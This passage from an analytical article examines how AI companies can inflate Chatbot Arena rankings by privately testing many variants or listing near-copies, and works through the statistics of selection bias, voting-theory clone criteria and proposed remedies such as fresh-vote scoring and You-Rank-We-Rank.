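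Arena's note also cites a scaling law for the bias, which the derivation above shows has the form C × √(ln M / n), where C is a constant, M is the number of variants and n is the number of battles. With 50 variants and 3,000 battles, the square root is 0.036, which Arena calls "tiny". But Arena leaves out C, which is about 491 on the Elo scale using the shortcut. Multiplying the two gives the same 17.7 points that Singh and colleagues obtained. The law does support Arena's point that the bias shrinks as votes accumulate, but it shrinks slowly.

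Whether 11 points is "negligible", as the note calls it, depends on how the scores are used. A model that leads another by 11 points wins 51.6% of their battles. No individual user would notice that difference, but near the top of the board it is worth several places.

### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Chatbot Arena itself, in two small experiments with Cohere's Aya-Vision models. The first used the pair of identical 8B copies, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The researchers did not tell the organisers that the copies were the same. They stopped at two copies to limit their use of volunteers' time, and they describe the result as a very conservative lower bound on the benefit.

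The gap of 17 points is close to what noise alone would produce. Arena's reply gives the two scores as 1069 and 1054, with a margin of 27 points on the first and 18 to 22 on the second. These margins correspond to standard errors of about 14 and 10 points, and 17 for the difference. Two identical models measured this imprecisely would differ by 14 points on average, and by 17 or more about a third of the time. With 3,000 battles each, the average gap would have been only 7 points, and a gap of 17 or more would have appeared about 6% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how much luck can separate two scores when the margins are wide, as they are early in a test.

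Cohere also gained less than the gap between the two scores. A single copy would have been equally likely to get either score, for an average of 1060.5, so keeping the better of the two gained 8.5 points. The formula predicts a gain of about 7 for two copies with these standard errors.

The second experiment used two different variants of the larger 32B model. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection, and each was slightly ahead on a different set of benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If these scores were about as noisy as those of the 8B copies, a gap of 38 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Visitors to the site probably preferred the higher-scoring variant, but the size of their preference is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the true difference of about 4 to 72 points.

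### Separating luck from real difference

Real development runs produce variants that differ in quality as well as in luck. To model this, suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ points around the family's average, while the standard error of measurement is still σ. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best of N exceeds the family's average by

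m_N × √(τ² + σ²)

If both sources of variation follow normal distributions, then on average τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead is real and the rest is luck.

If 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points and each is tested in 3,000 battles, the variance is 400 from quality and 40 from luck. The total is 440, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of 21. The top-scoring variant is expected to land 2.00 standard deviations, or 42 points, above the family's average. Quality accounts for 400/440 of this, or 38 points, and luck for the other 4. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of real variation.

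| True standard deviation among 27 variants | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 40 | 81 | 79 | 2 |

As the real differences between variants grow, the total gain rises and the part due to luck falls, because the best variant is more likely to win on merit. When the differences are small, the winner is mostly just the luckiest variant. Arena's simulation corresponds to the first row, where the part due to luck is largest and the total gain is smallest. The 100-point simulation has large real differences, like those in the last rows, but leaves out luck entirely.

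The two sides also use "bias" for different quantities. Singh and colleagues use it for the selected variant's whole gain over the family's average. In their appendix, they consider 50 variants with a true standard deviation of 20, report a bias of about 56 points, and conclude that it "does not vanish" however many votes come in. Calculating the expected maximum exactly gives 47 points instead. Of these, only the 4 points due to luck make the published score wrong, and fresh votes would remove them. The other 43 would remain because they reflect how much more voters like the selected variant than the family's average.

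How much private variants differ is largely unknown. Singh and colleagues had no access to the final scores of Meta's models or any other company's. Their 32B experiment allows a rough estimate: two variants scored 38 points apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 27 in measured scores, or about 24 after removing noise. That is close to the 20 in the worked example, but a single pair of models is compatible with almost any value, including zero. If 20 is right, the expected real difference between those two variants is about 28 points, and the other 10 are noise.

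### Whether the real part is a fair gain

Arena regards finding the best model as part of a benchmark's job. It also argues in its reply that any sizeable increase in score must come from a substantial improvement in the model, and the calculation supports this at 3,000 votes. With a true standard deviation of 20, nine tenths of the gain is real, and people who use the released model for the kind of conversation they would have on the site benefit from the choice. They benefit only if the provider releases the model it tested, which Meta did not do when it published the downloadable Maverick.

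Critics complain that some providers get more attempts than their rivals, and this complaint applies whether the variants differ through luck, quality or both. Suppose two providers' variants come from the same distribution, and one provider tests 27 and submits the best while the other submits a single variant chosen at random. All 28 measured scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the second provider has only a 1 in 28 (3.6%) chance of coming out ahead. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the first provider could expect to draw level even if its family were 42 points worse on average, with its typical model losing 56% of battles against the other family's. Singh and colleagues show the same effect with two simulated families, in which the weaker one overtakes the stronger by testing more variants.

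In practice, a company with one submission chooses it using its own tests rather than at random. If these tests predict the arena's votes well, the company can find its best variant without the arena. Singh and colleagues argue that this often fails because final candidates tend to excel at different tasks, so choosing between them means compromising across many evaluations. Their two 32B models, for example, both scored highly on Cohere's internal tests but were 38 points apart on the arena. An extra private test on the arena helps a company more when its own tests are worse at predicting the votes.

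The ranking is thus more reliable for choosing a chat model than for comparing companies. Someone choosing a model can rely on the part of a high score that reflects the model's real quality. An investor who reads first place as evidence that one company builds better models than another would be misled, because one company may have tested 27 variants and the other only one. If both had tested 27 variants with the same standard deviation, each would have gained about 42 points and neither would have an advantage.

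The critics also object that voters on one website may not want what other users need. Arena replied, The Decoder reported, that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". But Arena's users are not typical of everyone who uses AI. According to Singh and colleagues, they are disproportionately software developers and pose many puzzles and mathematics problems. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also cut prompts off at 12,000 characters, which excluded work on long documents.

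How much of the gain carries over to another use depends on how closely arena voters' preferences match those of the people using the model for that purpose. In the worked example, the winner's true score is 1.9 standard deviations above its family's average. If r is the correlation between a variant's appeal in the arena and its usefulness for another task, such as legal drafting, the expected gain on that task is r × 1.9 standard deviations. Lawyers would get about half the gain if the correlation were 0.5 and none if it were zero. If it were negative, they would get a worse model, on average, than a random pick would give them.

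Neither side has measured the relevant correlation, which is the one among variants of a single model. The correlation is probably high across the whole leaderboard, because a much more capable model tends to be better at nearly everything. It is probably lower among finalists, because a company has already screened them for similar results on its own tests. Any remaining differences between them in the arena are more likely to come from qualities those tests leave out, such as tone, length or formatting. The experimental Maverick ranked as high as it did at least partly because of its long, chatty answers.

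## Entering several near-copies of one model

A provider can benefit from luck without any private testing by publicly listing several near-identical versions of a model, leaving every score on display, and getting credit for whichever version ranks highest. Readers often judge a company by its top entry, and betting markets have adopted the same rule. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a 2025 market that pays out on "the company that owns the model with the highest arena score". In November 2026, a third model from Google's Gemini 4 family joined two others near the top of the text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* described the new model as giving the company "another contender" in that month's betting.

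The gain from luck follows the same formula as for private variants. If a provider lists five identical models and each plays 3,000 battles, the highest of the five scores will be 7.4 points too high on average. After a private test, fresh votes correct this error because the provider has already committed to one model. Public copies keep changing places as votes arrive, and the provider gets credit for whichever is on top that day, so the advantage shrinks only as the scores become more precise. It falls to 3.7 points once each copy has played 12,000 battles.

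### An extra chance and a new competitor

Hays and colleagues studied when this kind of copying is beneficial. They assume that every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model and that every pair of models receives the same number of votes. These assumptions favour the platform, because its ranking method fits the data perfectly and would find the true order with unlimited votes. Any benefit from copying must therefore come from the limited number of votes.

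In their analysis, a provider gains by having the top model in a ranking that matters to it, whether that is the whole leaderboard or a narrower group, such as open-weight models or models below a certain price. The narrower groups help explain why companies enter models that cannot win overall. For example, OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 that were clearly weaker than its flagship.

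Adding a copy has two effects on the provider's chances:

- **The lottery-ticket effect.** The copy plays its own battles and gets its own lucky or unlucky score, which gives the provider another chance to come first. This effect always helps.
- **The new-competitor effect.** The copy also plays against every other model, and those results shift all the fitted scores. A strong copy makes most existing models lose more often, while a weak one gives them extra wins. The original model may gain or lose from the shift.

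Hays and colleagues prove that the new-competitor effect becomes small when an arena has many models and many votes per pair. They call a model competitive if, in rankings that matter to its provider, it has at least some fixed minimum chance of coming first and there is at least the same chance that none of the provider's models will. Their main theorem is that, for any such minimum, adding a copy of a competitive model raises the provider's expected reward once the arena has enough models and votes per pair. A copy wouldn't help if the model had no chance of winning or the provider were already certain to win.

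The theorem requires many votes, even though luck matters less when votes are plentiful. The definition of a competitive model explains why. As votes accumulate, a model keeps a real chance of winning only if its true strength is very close to the leader's. Fewer models then qualify as competitive, but those that do still benefit from an extra chance, while the disturbance from the new competitor has faded. The theorem does not specify how many votes or models are enough, so it cannot be used to determine whether copying helps on a particular leaderboard.

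A simple example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose n providers each enter one model of the same quality, so that each has a 1/n chance of first place. If one of them enters k copies instead, the board has k + n − 1 equally good entries, all equally likely to come first. That provider's chance of winning rises to

k / (k + n − 1)

If one of ten providers enters five copies of its model, its chance rises from 10% to 5/14, or 36%, and each rival's chance falls to about 7%. Entering nine copies raises the provider's chance to 50%.

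The rivals can do the same. If all ten providers enter five copies, each again has a 10% chance of winning, but the board now has 50 entries. If the number of votes has not changed, each entry receives a fifth as many as before, and its standard error is 2.2 times as large. The ranking is less accurate and no provider has an advantage, but a provider that went back to a single entry would have only a 1 in 46 chance of winning.

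### How many places a copy gains

Hays and colleagues simulated the effect under realistic conditions, using the scores on Arena's six largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. For each model in turn, they added one to five copies, generated artificial votes for every pair of models and refitted the ranking. Every pair received that leaderboard's average number of votes per pair. They then compared the rank of the best-placed copy with the model's rank when it had no copies.

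Copying raised models' ranks on average on every leaderboard, though each further copy helped a little less than the one before. The gains were largest on the Coding, Expert and Multiturn leaderboards, where pairs of models had fewer than 30 votes on average and some models rose about eight places with one copy. The gains were much smaller on the main Text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair.

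The number of places gained depends on how closely the models are scored as well as on the number of votes. On a leaderboard with 300 models and ten votes per pair, each model would play about 3,000 battles, and the better of two copies would score 3.6 points too high on average. That would raise it eight places only where there were more than two models per point. Hays and colleagues found that the models with the largest gains were in such crowded parts of the leaderboard. Near the top of the text leaderboard in November 2026, where places were about two points apart, 3.6 points would raise a model fewer than two places.

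In the simulation, the benefit mostly disappeared for the very best and very worst models, because scores are more spread out at both ends and a model that already ranks second can rise only one place. Counting places gained understates the value of a copy at the top, because moving from second to first could bring a provider headlines and settle a betting market in its favor, while moving from 60th to 52nd may go unnoticed.

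The design probably also understates how much a newly listed copy would gain. Each simulated copy received as many votes as an established model, but Arena can list a new model after only 1,000 votes. A new copy's early score would be noisier, giving it a better chance of ranking several places too high, at least for a while.

### When voters disagree

Extra votes reduce the luck that makes copying worthwhile, but a near-copy can also help for a reason unrelated to luck. Suppose 60% of voters prefer model A to model B, and the other 40% prefer B to A, so A beats B head to head. B's provider then enters B', a slightly worse version of B that every voter ranks below B. The 60% rank the three models A, B, B', and the 40% rank them B, B', A.

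| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B' | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B' | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest average, although no voter has changed their mind and A still beats B in 60% of their battles. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order. A leads B by 70 Elo points when they are the only two models, but B leads A by 53 when B' joins and every pair gets the same number of votes.

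Hays and colleagues include a proof that, when every pair has the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry ranking always orders models by their average win rates. Arena does not show all pairs equally often, but it reweights the votes to compensate, so a rarely shown B' would still count about as much as any other opponent. More votes would not restore A to first place either, because the percentages in the table are the voters' real preferences.

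The trick works when B beats B' much more often than A does. In the example, B's win rate against B' is 40 percentage points higher than A's, which outweighs A's initial lead of 20 percentage points. This could not happen if all voters followed one Bradley-Terry model, because A, being stronger, would then beat B' more often than B did. An exact copy would not help either, because B would win only half its battles against it while A won 60%, leaving A 70 rating points ahead. B' has to be similar enough to B to appeal to the same voters, but recognisably worse. In this example, B would need to win more than 80% of its battles against B'.

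The effect is much smaller on a large leaderboard. Among 427 models, B' is one of B's 426 opponents, and the same 40-point difference would move B by roughly one point relative to A. A provider would need several such near-copies to gain a place or two. The effect could matter more on a new or specialised board with a few dozen models.

Some evidence suggests that a company's other models make favourable opponents. Liu, Gemp and colleagues compared 17 models on 500 prompts selected by the Arena team (*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025). The three top-ranked models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each gained most from comparisons with models in their own family. The researchers speculate that companies decide whether to release a model partly by checking that it beats their earlier or smaller ones. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged all the answers, so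 the result may partly reflect its preferences rather than those of human voters.

### Independence of clones

Voting theorists have studied the same problem in elections. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with Tideman's run for class treasurer at age 12. His opponent was Michelle, and he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11 because the two friends split their supporters.

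When each voter names one candidate, similar candidates take votes from each other. Tideman pointed out that the Borda rule has the opposite fault. It gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, so a candidate benefits if every voter places a near-copy directly below it. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to this rule. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) connects the Borda rule to the Bradley-Terry fits that developers use to train models on preference data.

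Tideman defined a group of candidates as clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any of them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions when someone removes a clone from the ballot:

- The removal does not change whether one of the clones wins.
- The removal does not change whether any particular outsider wins.

B and B' are clones in this sense, because no voter places A between them. The average-win-rate ranking fails both conditions, since removing B' makes A the winner instead of B.

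Tideman's ranked pairs rule goes through the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. In the example, it first places B above B', because that result was unanimous. It then places A above both, and A wins with or without B' on the ballot. The original rule could fail when some margins were tied, but *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) added a tie-breaking method that fixed this.

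Ranked pairs would correct the distortion caused by disagreement, but not the distortion caused by luck. Tideman's definition assumes that voters rank all the candidates, so clones are next to each other on every ballot. An arena voter sees only two answers, and two copies of a model collect votes from different people on different prompts. Identical models therefore end up with different records, as Singh and colleagues' two copies of Aya-Vision-8B did, and the provider can still benefit from the luckier copy under a rule that satisfies the criterion.

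*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested how copies affect several ranking methods when samples are limited. The researchers placed copies directly above or below the originals in simulated task rankings, then measured how accurately each method ordered the eight original agents. Errors generally increased, especially for the top three places. A version of Elo that processes results in batches was among the better performers, although Elo has no formal protection against clones. Some of the added error may have come from spreading the same number of samples over more agents.

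*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents a rating method that exact copies cannot affect. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses a task and two others each choose a model. The method finds an equilibrium, a mix of choices from which no player expects to gain by switching to any single alternative. A model's rating is the change in payoff a player would expect from switching to it, which is at most zero. If several equilibria exist, the method selects one in which switching would lower the players' expected payoffs as much as possible. Adding an exact copy of a model only repeats a condition that the equilibrium already satisfies, so all the ratings stay the same.

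Marris and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs favour rock on average. When they filled the population with strategies close to paper, a rating based on average results ranked scissors first. Their own method still rated all three equally. Copies can thus change how other entries rank by changing how often each one meets an opponent it tends to beat.

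Liu and colleagues developed a related equilibrium rating and tested it by adding duplicates of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. The model's Elo rank had fallen sharply by the time they had added 250 duplicates, but it stayed in first place under the equilibrium ratings even after 500.

These methods are difficult to use on an arena because they need results for every model on every prompt or task, and each arena prompt normally receives answers from only two models. Marris and colleagues therefore used data from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks that all the models had attempted. Their method placed four models in a tie for first. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of models on ordinary hardware but would be difficult to scale much further.

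Equilibrium ratings can also discard useful information. In the example of A, B and B', the equilibrium consists entirely of A, so the method rates B and B' only by their results against A. Each wins 40% of those battles, so they tie for second place even though every voter prefers B to B'. The guarantee for exact copies also doesn't remove the benefit of luck, because it applies only when the copies' recorded results are identical, which would almost never happen with noisy votes.

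### Telling a copy from a distinct product

A simpler remedy would be to allow only one entry for each distinct model, but the platform would then have to decide what counts as distinct. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows how difficult this is. In September 2025, Arena listed ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 under separate names for ByteDance's own service and an outside host, explaining that the hosting differed. A few days later, it began removing the rare battles in which a model was paired with itself because two services were supplying it at once. In July 2026, it listed Claude Opus 5 twice, at its "high" and "max" reasoning settings.

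Separate entries like these can show customers whether the more expensive setting gives better answers, or whether one host runs the model less well than another. The entries also give the provider extra chances at a high score, but only if they are almost equally good. With 3,000 battles each, the average gain from two equal entries is 3.6 points. It falls to 1.6 if one entry is truly 5 points weaker, and to 0.6 if it is 10 points weaker.

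Two different models of equal strength would benefit their provider as much as two copies of one model. Banning copies would therefore stop a company from creating this advantage with almost no effort, but a company with many strong products would still have it.

Arena's listing policy has no stated limit on public entries per provider, but it makes entering near-copies less convenient. Each model must be generally available to the public, and a newly launched one must stay accessible for at least 30 days. Arena may also retire a model when a newer one from the same series appears. These rules would not prevent a company from offering several slightly different versions at once.

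A platform could look for copies by comparing the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. This is straightforward for models whose weights are public, but companies rarely share the weights of proprietary ones. Hays and colleagues note that a provider could also change the weights slightly to evade the check. Two entries may also have the same weights but differ in the amount of reasoning they do, as with Claude Opus 5, so a match would not prove that one was redundant.

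The platform could instead send both models the same prompts and compare their answers. Procaccia and colleagues suggest measuring the similarity between texts by converting each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculating the distance between the lists. An answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym would be very close to the original. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The platform would need many answers to tell this variation from a real difference between models. A provider could also disguise a copy by changing its tone or formatting.

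Battle records can also provide evidence that two entries are near-copies. Liu and colleagues treat two entries as clones if they get the same results against every opponent on every prompt, and assign a similarity between 0 and 1 when the results differ. Arena records are too noisy to compare this way opponent by opponent. With 30 votes per matchup, even two identical models' win rates against the same opponent would differ by about 10 percentage points on average. Pooling results across hundreds of opponents would reduce the noise, but similar results would not prove copying, because unrelated rival products may also perform alike.

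The provider knows which of its entries are copies. Hays and colleagues propose a remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, that uses the provider's own ranking of its models instead of detecting copies.

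## Submission rules that reduce the gain from extra entries

A platform can make extra entries less rewarding by changing which models providers may submit, which results it publishes and which votes it counts. Singh and colleagues urged Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private variants. Arena chose instead to flag the scores of privately tested models until those models have collected enough votes after release. Hays and colleagues proposed adjusting the scores using each provider's ranking of its own models.

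The table applies these rules to two earlier examples: releasing the best of 27 private variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and publicly listing five identical copies of a model. Every model plays 3,000 battles.

| Rule | Average gain from 27 private variants | Average gain from five public copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 points (38 real, 4 luck) | 7 points |
| Publish every score | 42 | 7 |
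| At most three private variants | 18 (16 real, 2 luck) | 7 |
| Count only fresh votes | 38 (all real) | 7 |
| You-Rank-We-Rank | 42 | About 0 |

### Publishing every score

If Arena published every private result, the winning variant would still lead the family's average by 42 points, but readers would know it was the best of 27.

Readers could also estimate how much of the lead was luck, which they could not do from the number of variants alone. If the 27 published scores had a standard deviation of 21 points and each had a standard error of 6, noise would explain only about a tenth of the variance, and readers could estimate the luck at about 4 points. If the standard deviation were only 6 points, noise could explain all the variance, and the winner's whole lead of about 13 points would probably be luck.

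Publishing every pre-release result would have drawbacks. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. Adding all of those tests would have lengthened the leaderboard by about three quarters, mostly with models that nobody could use. It would also have shown rivals what each company was developing. A platform could reduce both problems by listing the results separately and publishing them only when the provider releases a model from the same family.

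Medicine has tried a similar reform. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

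This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, which rules out tougher comparison treatments. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, and later trials may have tested less effective treatments. The best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they might have reported success in nearly half of the later trials.

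A broader comparison found a smaller difference. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials of the same treatments and found that those not registered in advance tended to report larger benefits. Their odds ratios were on average 0.81 times those of trials registered in advance. If the trials registered in advance put a treatment's odds ratio at 0.80, for example, the others would put it at about 0.65, where a lower number means a larger benefit. The 95% interval for the 0.81 figure ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so chance could explain the difference. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of cancer drug trials, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009), which found that registered and unregistered trials were equally likely to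 favour the new drug. Registration probably reduces exaggeration, but its effect is much less certain than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

Many researchers also registered late. Dechartres and colleagues examined 225 registered trials and found that researchers had registered only 74 by the deadline and had registered 54 after collecting their main data. Late registration would not be a problem on an arena, because the platform runs all the tests itself and has a complete list of them from the start.

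The medical reform requires researchers to register one main outcome before they see any results, and Kaplan and Irvin credit this commitment for much of the change. Singh and colleagues' proposal to publish every arena score would reveal the number of attempts, but the provider could still choose its favourite after seeing the scores.

### Limiting the number of variants

Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each provider to testing, for example, three private variants at a time. In the table, a total limit of three cuts the gain from 42 points to 18. It also raises the chance that an equally good rival with a single variant would score higher, from 1 in 28 to 1 in 4.

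Of the 24 points lost under the limit, though, about 22 reflect real quality, because the company releases a variant that voters like less, and only 2 come from reduced luck. Arena's argument that a benchmark should help companies find their best model is therefore a stronger objection to a strict cap than to the other rules. The cap would help anyone who wants to compare companies, but people who use the released models would, on average, get slightly worse ones.

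A company limited to three variants at a time could still test 27 in nine rounds. Singh and colleagues also propose a cap on variants per model launch, which would prevent this but require Arena to decide what counts as a launch. They want either limit to apply to the company as a whole. A separate allowance for each type or size of model would be impossible to check when the model runs on the company's own servers.

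The platform must also know who is behind each submission. The test server for the ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had exceeded this limit by using at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. One account could have made about 48 submissions over the whole period.

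The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. Baidu dismissed the team leader, Ren Wu, after concluding that he had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu denied cheating. According to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), he argued that the limit applied to each person, so five co-authors could make about 260 submissions. Even on that reading, the team could have made only ten a week, and Wu acknowledged that it had exceeded that number twice.

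Luck probably gave Baidu only a small advantage. AIwire put its error rate at 4.58% on 100,000 test images, compared with 4.8% for Google. With that many images, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good systems made independent errors, the best would look about 0.18 points better than it was, slightly less than Baidu's lead of 0.22. Similar systems tend to fail on the same images, which makes the advantage from luck smaller. The organisers also objected that the team could use its test results to decide what to develop next, which may have helped more than choosing the luckiest system.

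Arena would be harder to deceive with extra accounts, because it has to connect to each model and send the result to a provider. A company could still submit variants through a subsidiary or a partner. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) accepted services built on another company's models if the operator disclosed those models. By October 2026, Arena listed only "first-party foundation models", which makes it harder to use a partner for public entries.

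Arena still has no cap per provider, but it limits private models across the platform as a whole. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so private models can fill at most 40% of the places in battles. The rules do not prevent one company from using most of that share.

### Counting only fresh votes

If the platform discards votes from private tests and scores a released model only on new votes, the selection bias disappears no matter how many variants the provider tried.

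If the platform keeps the old votes and adds new ones, the bias fades more slowly. With n₀ test votes and n₁ fresh votes, the remaining bias is roughly

initial bias × n₀ / (n₀ + n₁)

Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants is rated almost 13 points too high after 3,000 test votes. If those votes still count toward its score, it is 7.6 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes and 3.2 after 9,000, and it takes about 35,000 to bring the bias below one point. In its 2025 reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena wrote that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because it constantly collects new data. That is too optimistic unless Arena drops the test votes.

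Dropping the earlier votes makes the score less precise at first. The standard error is about 8 points with only the 2,000 fresh votes, compared with 5 points with all 5,000. The platform must either wait longer to publish or accept a wider margin of error.

Arena has published little about how far scores move once fresh votes arrive. Its changelog describes two relevant updates in 2026:

- On 5 May, two weeks after listing OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2, Arena updated its score to reflect the site's full user base.
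- On 12 July, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised boards using only votes cast since 1 July. It had first listed the model in June.

Neither entry includes the old and new scores, and the July entry gives no reason for the change. The second update does show that Arena can discard earlier votes.

A measured drop could be luck wearing off, but it could also occur because people who try a model after a publicised launch ask different questions from those who met it under a code name. Comparing models chosen from many private variants with models that had only one would help separate the two effects. To do this, outsiders would need the date of each vote and the number of variants behind each model. LMArena promised in 2025 to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the October 2026 policy promises only "portions" of the data.

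Fresh votes don't remove the real advantage of choosing among many variants, which accounts for 38 of the 42 points in the table. They also don't reduce the gain from public copies.

### How Arena's policy changed

The original policy dates from 1 March 2024. The 31 May version (LMSYS, 2024) already allowed private testing and early withdrawal, but it did not mention multiple variants or require fresh votes after a release. The passage on anonymous testing was public by 30 April, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog (Willison, 2024).

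After Singh and colleagues published their audit in 2025, Arena promised to mark some scores as "provisional". It did so in its policy of 27 May 2025, where it also stated for the first time that every provider could test multiple variants. The mark applied only if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time, and it stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Meta's 27 variants would probably have triggered it. But a provider could avoid the mark by testing exactly ten variants. The best of ten equally good variants still gains 9.8 points from luck, more than three quarters of the gain from 27.

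On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that had been through anonymous testing, even if the provider had tried only one variant. Providers that tested fewer than eleven variants had previously been exempt. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena no longer says how many that is. A preliminary score still appears on the leaderboard, so a company can announce its model's rank before the tag comes off.

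By the spring of 2026, Arena had added a way to list a model shortly before its official release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, requires the provider to promise publicly to release the model within two weeks and to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

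This condition addresses the problem in the Llama 4 Maverick case, where the ranked model was not the one people could download. It applies only to the early-release route, and enforcement depends on someone noticing that the ranked and released models differ. Users could compare the two Mavericks because Meta had published the weights of one. They would find it harder to detect a small change in a model that runs only on its maker's servers.

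The version in force in late October 2026 keeps these rules. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes applies to private results as well as public listings. In May 2025 the usual minimum was 3,000, although Arena could stop earlier if the score was precise enough. Scores based on fewer votes vary more by chance, so the best of 27 equally good variants gains about 22 points after 1,000 votes each, compared with 13 after 3,000. Providers may still withdraw models from private tests, though not from public ones.

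### You-Rank-We-Rank

None of Arena's rules prevents a provider from benefiting when one of several public copies of a model scores high by chance. Hays and colleagues' mechanism would require each provider to rank its own models in advance. The platform would then fit the usual Bradley-Terry scores and cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model its provider ranked above it.

Suppose a provider enters two identical copies, ranks copy A above copy B, and the votes produce scores of 1300 and 1310. Because the copies are identical, each is equally likely to get the higher score.

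| Copy A's score | Copy B's score | Corrected score of A | Corrected score of B | Provider's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1310 | 1300 | 1310 | 1300 | 1310 |
| 1300 | 1310 | 1300 | 1300 | 1300 |

The provider's best corrected score averages 1305, the same as it would with a single copy. Under the ordinary method, its best score would be 1310 in both cases. No model can finish above the one its provider ranked first, so the provider's best score is always that model's score, and adding lower-ranked copies cannot raise it.

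The idea comes from academic peer review, where researchers have proposed asking authors to rank their own papers. When reviewers' scores contradict an author's ranking, that method averages the scores involved. Averaging would work less well here because the provider would keep half the gain from copying. In the second row, both copies would receive 1305, so the provider's best score would average 1307.5 over the two cases.

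Unlike a ban on copies, the mechanism also removes the extra chances at a high score that a company gets from submitting several different models of equal strength. If it submits five, its best score is still that of the one it ranked first. However, its lower-ranked models would be underrated. With 3,000 battles per model, the model it ranks fifth would score about 7 points too low on average, because it receives the lowest of five noisy scores.

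### How strong the guarantee is

Hays and colleagues prove that entering each distinct model once is approximately the best strategy. For any margin, however small, no other combination of copies can raise a provider's expected reward by more than that margin once the arena has enough models and enough votes per pair. This holds whatever rankings the providers submit. The guarantee is approximate because the new-competitor effect remains. The proof does not specify how many votes or models are enough, and neither does their theorem on why copying helps.

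Their simulations on Arena's six largest leaderboards suggest the remaining effect is small. Copying gained almost nothing on average, even on boards where a single copy had raised some models by about eight places under the ordinary method. A few models, mostly in crowded parts of the ranking, still rose by up to about two places.

The correction can also make the leaderboard more accurate. Suppose every measured score is within 12 points of the true one and a provider ranks its models correctly. Each model's corrected score is the lowest measured score among that model and those ranked above it. Because the model has the lowest true score in that group, its corrected score is also within 12 points of its true score. The correction therefore cannot increase the largest error on the board. In the simulations, the corrected ranking was closer to the true order on all six boards. When Hays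 and colleagues added random errors to the providers' rankings, the mechanism still outperformed the ordinary method in most cases. It lost its advantage only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models.

All of this assumes that voters' preferences differ only by chance. When they differ in other ways, a near-copy can still help, as B' helped B in the earlier example. The provider would rank B first, so the correction would leave B's inflated score unchanged.

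### When a provider benefits from a false ranking

A provider sometimes has no reason to rank its models honestly. Hays and colleagues describe a company with a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model. The closed model has no realistic chance of leading the overall board, but the open-weight model could come first among open-weight models.

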